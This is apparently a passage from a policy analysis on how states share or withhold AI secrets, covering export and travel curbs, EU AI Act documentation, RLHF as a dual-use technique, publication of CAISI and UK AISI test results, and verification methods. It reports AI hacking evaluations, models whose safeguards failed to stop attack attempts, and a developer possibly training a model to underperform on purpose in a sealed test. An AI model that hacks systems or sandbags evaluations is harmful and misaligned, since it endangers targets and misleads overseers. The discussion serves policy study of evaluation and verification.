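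Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, supports this reading. The owners agreed to sell for $2 billion, and Beijing made Meta unwind the deal. If the Chinese government had only been protecting the owners' property, it would have let them sell. Security concerns or a wish to keep a strong industry at home could explain the decision. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 welcomed the draft controls as bargaining chips against American chip restrictions. The commerce ministry says that the rules target no particular country, but it also gave other governments a reason to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, by promising easier exports for some kinds of cooperation between members.

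Export rules do little to control know-how, because researchers can take it with them when they travel. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun requiring some AI researchers, founders and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September Bloomberg reported that the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of some executives, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Both reports relied on anonymous sources. The legal basis is better documented. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes rules in force since 15 September that let officials stop citizens from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological security" or break technology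 export law.

These limits may not keep much know-how in China. Ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before the government considers them important enough to restrict. The limits could also hinder cooperation on safety, since a Chinese researcher who needs official permission to attend a meeting will probably be careful about what they say there.

The United States relies more on persuasion. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026), Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their most advanced AI, including by helping to vet staff. He also told the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI, and the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. Washington may therefore know some Chinese training secrets, and it would have an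 ordinary security reason not to disclose them, because describing a secret can reveal how a spy obtained it.

### What the EU can ask for

The EU comes closest to having an official channel for training secrets. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation. It must cover the model's architecture and size, its training methods and main design choices, where the data came from and how the developer filtered it, and the computing power and time used in training. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk.

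The AI Office receives the documentation only if it asks for it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, of which the AI Office is part, has been able to enforce its requests for information. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

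The public gets much less. Developers must use the AI Office's template to publish a summary of their training data, including the main datasets and the most heavily used websites. They report sizes in broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens for text. A copyright holder may learn whether a developer used a particular large website, but a competitor would learn little about how to build a similar dataset.

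| | What the AI Office can ask for | What the developer must publish | What usually stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Description of training methods and main design choices | Nothing | Exact settings and failed experiments |
| Data | Sources, amounts and filtering methods | Summary of main sources | The datasets |
| Know-how | Computing power and training time | Nothing | Nearly everything |
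| Weights | Access for testing, if documents are not enough | Nothing | The file itself |

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep trade secrets confidential, request only what is strictly necessary and delete information they no longer need. No public agreement appears to let them pass training documentation to foreign regulators. The AI Office can request information only to enforce the act, and it has little power over a developer that never brings its model to the European market.

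### A technique that makes a model both safer and more capable

A common proposal is for rivals to share methods for making AI safe but keep secret their methods for making it capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four areas of safety research by the risk that cooperation would advance a rival's capabilities, leak sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds that shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI may be suitable for cooperation. Neither requires a country to explain how it trains its models.

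The division is much harder to apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique researchers developed largely to make AI follow human wishes. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

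1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

so a lead of one point means that about 73% of people should prefer A. The developers then train the original model to write answers that score highly.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made OpenAI's models more useful and, in some respects, safer. People preferred the answers of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When asked to be respectful, the RLHF models produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. RLHF on a model of GPT-3's size took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

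Those who favour sharing a technique such as RLHF can point out that a rival able to build a large model will build it anyway. RLHF makes the model more likely to do what its operators ask and to refuse to help a stranger make a poison. If one of the rival's agents misbehaves, the damage may reach other countries. The technique is also cheap and takes little space to describe, so the rival would probably discover it before long, and secrecy would only prolong the period in which its models were less safe.

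The opposing argument is that an obedient model is more useful for nearly everything, including war. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 drew heavy investment into AI. Trump's June memorandum also treats some of the same qualities as military advantages, and tells agencies to prioritise research on reliability and "steerability", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards chosen objectives. Many safety researchers would describe their own aims in similar words. A rival would choose its own objectives, and could train its models to please censors or generals.

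Whether to share a technique that makes AI more reliable depends largely on what the rival would do without it. For example, a rival's army might have a planning model that misreads 5% of orders, so commanders give it only 100 orders a month and it makes five mistakes. If a shared technique cuts the error rate to 0.5% and commanders then give the model 10,000 orders a month, it will make 50 mistakes. If the army had already been giving it 10,000 orders, the technique would have cut the mistakes from 500 to 50. Sharing makes sense when a rival already relies on an unreliable system, but much less sense when the unreliability is limiting how much the rival uses it.

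Locks on nuclear weapons prevented unauthorised use without making the warheads more effective. The nearest equivalents in AI are tools for checking or monitoring a finished model. The practices that Bessent hoped to exchange with China mostly concern testing rather than training.

Researchers published reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so no government had to decide whether to share it. Developers now publish less about how they train their leading models. If a government testing institute learned of a similar technique, and the developer allowed it to share the details, the government might have to decide whether to tell a rival state.

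## Results of governments' own tests

Government testers usually learn more about what a model can do than about how its developer made it. Governments share a good deal about how they test models but publish few of the results.

### The layers of an evaluation

An evaluation consists of a method, a set of questions, the model's raw outputs, a score and a judgement. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model that anyone can download, includes a hacking test called ExploitBench that has all five parts.

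Testers give the model a faulty version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the patch that repairs the fault, then ask it to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 real faults found since 2023. The raw outputs are the attacks the model writes and the logs of its attempts. Testers check each attack for 16 signs of success, from a crash to complete control of the program, and the score is the percentage of these that the model achieves. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Using this and other tests, CAISI judged that the model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

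| Layer | Usual practice of CAISI and UK AISI | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Published in outline, often in detail | Repeat the test |
| Questions | Published for many tests of hacking, science and mathematics, and kept secret for others, including biology | Train a model on the answers, or learn which dangerous topics worry the testers |
| Raw outputs | Almost never published | Copy a working attack |
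| Score | Published for some models | Compare models, or pick the one easiest to misuse |
| Judgement | Published with the score, or sent privately to officials and the developer | Decide whether to buy a model, restrict it or try to overtake it |

Governments readily share testing methods. CAISI ran ExploitBench on Inspect, a free testing program that UK AISI wrote, and the ten members of the institutes' network compare their procedures.

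Some test questions have to stay secret for scores to be meaningful, because developers can train on published ones, deliberately or by accident. In CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese model scored 74% on a public test of software repair, close to the 81% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and kept private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

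To get from many scores to one judgement, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It assumes that the chance that model i solves task j is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

where θ<sub>i</sub> is the model's ability and δ<sub>j</sub> is the difficulty of the task. It finds the values that best fit the results and puts them on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then compared DeepSeek with the trend in American models and judged that it was about eight months behind.

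### CAISI's record before June 2026

On 5 May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. There are far fewer public reports.

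By that date CAISI had published three evaluations of Chinese models. NIST announced one, on several DeepSeek models, in September 2025 under the title *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The others covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it had also published two joint reports with its British counterpart, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The institutes tested both models before release and published the reports afterwards. They reported that o1 solved 45% of a public set of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tried. Even if the total of 40 evaluations includes all five of these, at least 35 had produced no comparable public report.

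Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Developers also often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards, and they would probably hesitate to do so if they expected every result to be published.

Other results stayed private for reasons mostly unrelated to the developers. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders were indecisive. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) describes a two-day exercise in October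 2024 in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. NIST finished its report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration, but held it back because it might conflict with the new administration's policies.

### The order of 2 June

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

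The order also asked for a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days. The period ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before public release, though many news reports describe it as the 30 days before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry had wanted 14.

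The order does not mention CAISI or require anyone to stop publishing. It also does not specify whether allied governments may see the classified results. It lists the Commerce Department only as an office to consult, and BGR found that the May draft omitted the department even from that list.

Officials finished the scheme by the start of August. They kept it confidential, and neither they nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

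### The halt in publication

Within days of the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented it. This account comes from unnamed people cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The White House gave no reason. Its spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and praised Cairncross's work.

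The same unnamed people also described a struggle for control. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and others were annoyed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI pressed the administration to preserve CAISI's role. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow releases. These accounts explain the timing of the halt better than any official statement, but the people giving them probably favored one side in the dispute.

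Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross on 26 June asking him to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its public work helped outside researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He also thought the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. The order lets the director decide which models count as covered, but is less clear about who decides on sharing. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked the commerce secretary on 13 August for the specific justification for the halt.

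The halt was not complete. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July (CAISI, 2026) and published it later that month. On 23 July it published an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, done jointly with the British institute, and updated it on 12 August. Either officials made an exception for Chinese models, or they let publication resume and then stopped it again. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent director (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

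CAISI could have resumed publishing in August if the government had wanted only a pause while it wrote the new rules. In November the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to see the testing scheme. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government had handed over 132 pages by mid-September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the group that month. The standard the government applies therefore remains largely secret, as do the results.

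### What the British institute publishes

UK AISI has published more than CAISI about American models. In May 2024 it reported tests of five models identified only by colours, so readers learned that all five had weak safeguards but not which models they were. By the end of that year it was naming models in its joint reports with the Americans. Its findings also appear in developers' own documents. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI.

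Money explains some of this. The AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and Transformer says the British institute has more than three times the staff. But CAISI also tested Fable and Mythos, and the public knows its findings mainly from the favourable verdict Anthropic reported. Unless a government publishes its own account, a developer can repeat the flattering part of the findings and leave out the rest.

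UK AISI still withholds a great deal. In a February 2024 statement of its approach, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and would publish only a selection of results, without proprietary, sensitive or national security information. In practice it describes many of its methods openly but withholds dangerous test questions, full logs and weaknesses that developers have not yet fixed. It also depends on developers for access to their models.

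The UK AI Security Institute's access to new models became less certain in the autumn. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported on 25 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. If the companies comply and launch soon after the American tests, the institute will have little time to test the models before their release.

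### Joint tests and Chinese tests

The institutes have released scores from their joint tests, mostly for models that anyone can download. In one Singapore-led exercise, members tested Google's Gemma 2 and French developer Mistral's Large model in ten languages and published the results in 2025. They wanted to improve the tests, not to rank the models.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is more revealing. It describes a simulated company network on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

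The text of the K3 report gives the American results as an average of unnamed models, although CAISI had named individual American models in its GLM-5.2 report a few days earlier. The two institutes may have left out the names because the results came from a joint project, or because American models did so well. Neither has explained the choice.

China tests models too, but its regulators publish little that compares with these reports. Developers must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The official standard sets out the method, which uses a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, mostly on political and social content, and requires at least 90% of answers to be acceptable. The internet regulator publishes the names of the services it has registered, but not their scores. The closest Chinese equivalent to the British and American reports comes from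 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which in 2025 published results for Chinese and American models on hacking, biology, deception and other risks. The paper is not a regulator's finding and does not reveal what officials learn from developers in private. Even so, it weakens Just Security's complaint that all the transparency comes from the American side.

### Reasons for withholding a score

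The most common defence of secrecy is that publishing results helps attackers. This is clearly true of raw outputs, since the log of a successful attack shows how to repeat it. It can also be true of test questions. ExploitBench can be public because Google has already fixed the faults it uses, but a test built from unfixed faults would show attackers what to exploit. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classifying the government's test stops adversaries from working out which attacks it can and can't detect.

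A score helps an attacker much less than attack logs or test questions would. A criminal could learn from the K3 report that one cheap model will help with hacking, and where it ranks, but could also learn this by asking the model. Before June, CAISI published scores while withholding attack logs and its private biology questions. The risk of helping attackers explains why it withheld those, but not why it should stop publishing scores. The exception is a score that shows a particular safeguard failing before its developer can repair it, which justifies delaying publication by weeks.

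A test score can also measure a country's ability to attack. The NSA both spies on foreign computer systems and protects American ones, so a model's hacking score indicates what the agency might be able to do with that model. Semafor argues that the tests mainly give the government a head start, and that officials would want to keep offensive uses private anyway.

CAISI's practice makes this reason look weaker for general tests. Its July report gave Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, a score of 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested all three with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off, so the figures are close to what a government user might obtain. Officials had five weeks after the halt to remove such a score if they thought it dangerous. The reason is much stronger for a test against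 a particular target, such as a rival's power grid, because the result would be a secret about a weapon more than about a model.

Commercial harm fits the earlier pattern better. CAISI published few of its many tests of American models, but it published critical reports on Chinese companies whose weights it could download without permission. Describing Z.ai's safeguards is no more dangerous than describing OpenAI's. The difference is that OpenAI, unlike Z.ai, had an agreement with CAISI and could stop cooperating.

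The 2024 reports came out after release, so they did not reveal launch plans. The remaining commercial concern is mostly harm from a bad review, which companies in other industries have to accept. Commercial concerns also do not explain why publication stopped in June, when OpenAI was asking the administration to strengthen CAISI.

There is less evidence that the United States withholds test results to gain a bargaining advantage. In May it published an estimate that the American lead was eight months, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to keep Beijing uncertain about that lead. In July it judged that GLM-5.2 matched an American model about six months older. However, these comparisons mostly cover models that companies had released. Scores for internal models would be much more useful in negotiation, and CAISI has published none for a model that was still internal to its developer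 at the time. When Bessent described what Washington hoped to exchange with Beijing, he mentioned testing methods, the kind of testing information that would give away the least.

CAISI might have left one kind of result out of its GLM-5.2 report for diplomatic reasons. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking included a chart scoring how closely the model followed Chinese Communist Party positions. The GLM-5.2 report has no such score, and Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped releasing these results although the administration's own AI plan called for them. Publishing the score would not help attackers or harm any American company. The omission came shortly before Xi's state visit in September, so officials may have wanted to avoid irritating China. But CAISI was short of staff and still published plenty that Moonshot and Z.ai would dislike, so lack of time is just as plausible.

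Secrecy may also give officials an advantage over American companies, because a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't easily argue that its model falls below it. Hickok warns that the order lets the administration choose winners and losers, because the administration also helps select which organisations get early access. The order forbids any compulsory licence, but a company that wants to sell to the government, or fears controls like those placed on Anthropic in June, may not feel free to refuse. No public evidence shows that officials have used the classified tests this way.

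### Checking the testers and warning others

The main argument for publishing test results is that it lets outsiders check both developers and governments. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI, which chose its tests before it saw the results and included questions DeepSeek could not have trained on, put the gap at eight months. Buyers who had only the company's figures would have overestimated the model.

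Published government scores can be wrong as well. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench in one July report, and the joint K3 report gave it 24%. The K3 report doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a change in the setup. The difference is small, but anyone can see it and ask about it. An error in a secret score can lead officials to restrict a harmless model or clear a dangerous one, and nobody outside will know to object. Publication matters more if the AP is right that CAISI's staff now answer informally to the White House, because critics could compare a published finding with a later decision.

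Publishing test results can also warn people quickly. Moonshot released K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes reported that the model could sometimes break into a weakly defended network. This gave defenders everywhere a few days' notice before the model was due to become free to download, and no government had to decide which others to warn.

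Supporters of secrecy can answer that publishing results allows less outside checking than it seems to. Outsiders can repeat ExploitBench, but they can't repeat PortBench or the biology tests without the questions. Comparisons with other industries are also imperfect. The US government publishes crash test data for cars, as the AP points out, but that data doesn't help anyone cause harm. High hacking scores can show criminals which models to use, or push a rival to catch up. A government could warn its allies privately, but this would leave out the businesses and smaller countries that use the same software.

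The more serious objection is that testing is voluntary, so a developer that fears bad publicity may stop submitting its models. The danger is real for an institute with no legal powers, but British experience suggests it is manageable. UK AISI named American models in its reports, and the companies kept submitting new ones for nearly two years and published its criticisms in their own documents. That access came into doubt in September, reportedly because of a request from the White House.

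## Disclosing part of a secret

A government that will not publish a secret may still share it in a limited way. It can tell a body that promises to keep it confidential, prove one fact about it without revealing the rest, or release an older or less detailed version. Diplomats and statisticians have long used confidential bodies and delayed figures, but proofs about AI models depend on technology still in development.

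### Telling a body that can keep a secret

During the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, Germany released drone photographs as evidence of atrocities. Serbian leaders learned from them what outsiders could see, and went back to destroy the mass graves and scatter the remains. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this problem a *disclosure dilemma*. A state would gain by showing whether somebody has kept the rules (the *incrimination benefit*), but the evidence would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm the state (the *adaptation cost*). The evidence may come from spies or from a company's private accounts.

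Carnegie and Carson think that publishing a conclusion without the sensitive details usually fails, because a court cannot convict on a bare conclusion and other governments will suspect the accuser of manipulating them. The accuser could show the details only to governments it trusts, but it often has to persuade many others. On the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, the United States might be willing to show raw intelligence to Britain and Australia but still need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

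As a third option, a state can show the details to a few vetted officials at an international body with a confidentiality system. The officials compare the details with other evidence and publish a finding that leaves them out. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal added such protections, including more closed hearings. The United States, which had long resisted handing over classified evidence, then supplied intelligence that helped the tribunal indict Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information.

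The strongest evidence in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) comes from the IAEA, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The paper combines new data on when states gave the agency intelligence with an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. After the agency strengthened its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence than before, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

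The comparison is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size, because much else changed at the same time. The end of the Cold War, which Carnegie and Carson argue made the reforms politically possible, may also have made governments readier to share intelligence with the agency whatever its rules. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 gave them another reason to share it. The fall in suspected facilities is harder still to attribute to the reforms, since South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all abandoned their nuclear ambitions around then for their own reasons. Similar results in other fields make the theory more convincing. For example, Carnegie and Carson report that companies' secrets reached the World Trade Organization more often after it tightened its confidentiality rules.

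The arrangement reduces openness because most member states have to accept a finding without seeing the evidence for it. The governments with the strongest intelligence services decide which evidence the body receives. A government can share what it knows about a rival but withhold what it knows about an ally, and outsiders will not know what it left out.

Leaks are another danger. In 2012 the Associated Press obtained a graph that supposedly showed Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion, and physicists soon pointed out that its figures were inconsistent. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, warned that careless handling of such material would seriously damage the IAEA's credibility. But the agency could hardly do without such material. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both the agencies that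 supply it and the bodies that receive it, but considers it critical to verifying arms control.

Some have suggested that the body gather its own intelligence. The Washington Institute's *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2009) proposed giving the IAEA a full intelligence office. Governments rarely agree to this because the office might one day spy on them.

An imperfect confidentiality system can still be useful. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states known for hacking to get into some of his organisation's systems, but that the systems still kept everyone else out. That is enough when the information must be kept from a small country with a hidden reactor. Such a system would be much less useful for AI secrets, because the United States and China worry most about each other and both are very good at hacking.

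### When the secret is one's own

The IAEA evidence concerns states informing on others, whereas the five categories of AI information mostly concern what a state would reveal about itself. Carnegie and Carson expect the two to work differently. A state that holds evidence of its own violation gains nothing by revealing it, so it keeps quiet however well the body protects the information. A government with a large compute stock or a powerful unreleased model also gains nothing by declaring it, since no agreement limits either and there is no violation to be cleared of. Better protection would make disclosure less risky but would not give the government a reason to disclose.

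The theory covers a state that wants to prove its innocence. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising its aircraft makers, and Canada held back company information that might have helped its defence. In a shipbuilding dispute with the EU, South Korea refused to reveal what its yards paid for materials, arguing that competitors would benefit. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding a violation.

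Something similar could happen if an agent built by an American company broke into a Chinese electricity firm. Washington would want to show that nobody had ordered the attack, but the logs proving this might reveal an unreleased model. A confidential body could examine the logs and report only whether they were consistent with an accident. The evidence supports this use of such a body for AI better than any other, because the state would have both a secret to protect and a reason to talk. The two governments would still have to agree on the examiners.

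States also disclose information about themselves when a treaty requires it and they get something in return. Most countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises them access to civilian nuclear technology. Chemical companies submit to inspection under managed access. International AI transparency arrangements include no comparable bargain.

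Confidentiality could also make it easier for a state to correct a mistake. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) argues that a state caught with a suspicious nuclear programme is more likely to comply if it can deny that it ever broke the rules, because its leaders then avoid public humiliation. A government might likewise withdraw a dangerous military system more readily if a confidential body raised the problem in private. But such a cover-up leaves inspectors with a poor record of what happened, which makes later violations harder to find.

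### Proving one fact and nothing else

In cryptography, a *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything more. Suppose a colour-blind official holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a colleague wants to prove that the colours differ without saying which ball is red. The official puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, brings them out and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the colleague could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1/2<sup>20</sup>, about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the official can be sure that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

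An AI developer could use the same idea to prove its model's test score. It would first publish a *fingerprint* of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight is altered. It would then prove that the weights with that fingerprint had produced the test answers. The tester would learn the score but nothing useful about the weights.

These proofs are hard to use because they require so much computing. In 2024 the zkLLM system needed up to 15 minutes to generate a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, while a single chip can finish the run itself in seconds. Some Chinese models now have more than 150 times as many parameters.

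In a sealed test, the developer and the tester both inspect a set of computers and the program that will run on them. The developer loads its encrypted weights and the tester loads its encrypted questions. The program decrypts both on those computers, runs the test and releases only the score. A Chinese institute could in principle measure an unreleased American model this way without obtaining the weights or revealing its questions. The developer would have to trust its most valuable file to computers that a rival had helped inspect, and the rival would have to trust that the developer had not trained the model to do badly on purpose.

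In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre of this kind, verified by both sides, to run such private computations. It would work alongside simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period.

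*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Three rely on people and need little preparation: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Nobody knows how well these would work against a government that chose loyal staff and kept the group small. The other three use security features built into the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Engineers could fit some versions of the external devices to existing chips, but insecure chips might have to be replaced before the built-in features could be trusted. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get round all three technical layers until research advances much further.

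Their working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, drew on 18 expert interviews. It found a plausible answer to every obstacle it identified, but these designs were still far from a device that both American and Chinese engineers had tried to break.

Even a perfect proof covers only what a state declares. Beijing could have a certified score for one American model and still not know whether a better model was running in another building. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared projects as a separate task, and point out that a cheating state will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the state will hide the data centre, and the chance of detection will be 30%.

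The technical methods therefore suit some categories much better than others. They could confirm an unreleased model's score or how much computing power a declared training run used. They are of little use for a drone's targeting system, which is too small for this kind of monitoring and whose score its owner may need to hide.

### Separating the signal from the secret

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control into *filterability*, a standard for any system that monitors AI. Under this standard, the system itself should separate the fact that shows compliance from other information, and the inspected state should be able to check both what the inspectors collected and what they kept and passed on. Daley adds that nobody yet knows whether monitoring of frontier computing can meet this standard against a hostile government.

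A yes-or-no answer can leak a secret if a rival can ask enough questions. Suppose a sealed test scores a model from 0 to 99 and reports only whether the score is above a threshold the tester chooses. The tester can ask about 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and find the exact score within seven questions. The rules therefore have to limit how many questions a rival may ask as well as what the answers may contain. Daley wants testers to measure this leakage, and also what a rival could work out by combining the answers with other data. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's data centres are.

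Like Vaynman, he warns that better analysis can make agreement harder. In the earlier example, a state could safely show 75% of its programme to a rival who needed to see 60%. New software might let the rival detect cheating after seeing only 50%. But if the same software also worked out military plans from the data, the state might feel safe showing only 45%. No deal would then be possible, even though the rival's monitoring had improved.

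Daley's historical example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year and Washington was asking for seven. Each government had based its number on how much doubt it would tolerate rather than on a scientific calculation, and inspections were also opportunities to spy. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

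Any limit on AI training would need similar judgements about how large a secret training run the monitoring system must be able to catch, and how quickly. Opponents of a deal can always describe an evasion that the system would miss, and demand more access than the other side will give. Daley suggests that experts from both sides test the monitoring methods together before negotiators take up positions. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. Two decades is too slow for AI, so he proposes short rounds of testing that either side could begin unofficially.

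### Delay, ranges and totals

Some methods of partial disclosure need no new technology. A government can wait to disclose a fact until it has lost most of its value, give a range instead of a figure, or publish a total without its parts. The table pairs each category with the method that seems to suit it best.

| Withheld category | Weaker form | What it would still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence programmes | Total: autonomous weapons approved each year | Which weapons, and where they fail |
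| National compute stocks | Range: for example, 2 to 4 million H100-equivalents | Each firm's share and the military's |
| Unreleased and internally used models | Delay: a description at launch, or after a year if there is no launch | Current capabilities |
| Training methods, data and weights | Delay: a summary of methods after two years | Weights, and any method still in use |
| Results of governments' own tests | Range: above or below an agreed danger level, once the developer has fixed any flaw | Questions, logs and exact scores |

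Delay can make disclosure much easier, as it did for South Africa. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear bombs and had since dismantled them. The government had denied having the bombs while they existed. After dismantling them, it opened its records to the IAEA, whose inspectors could check the account.

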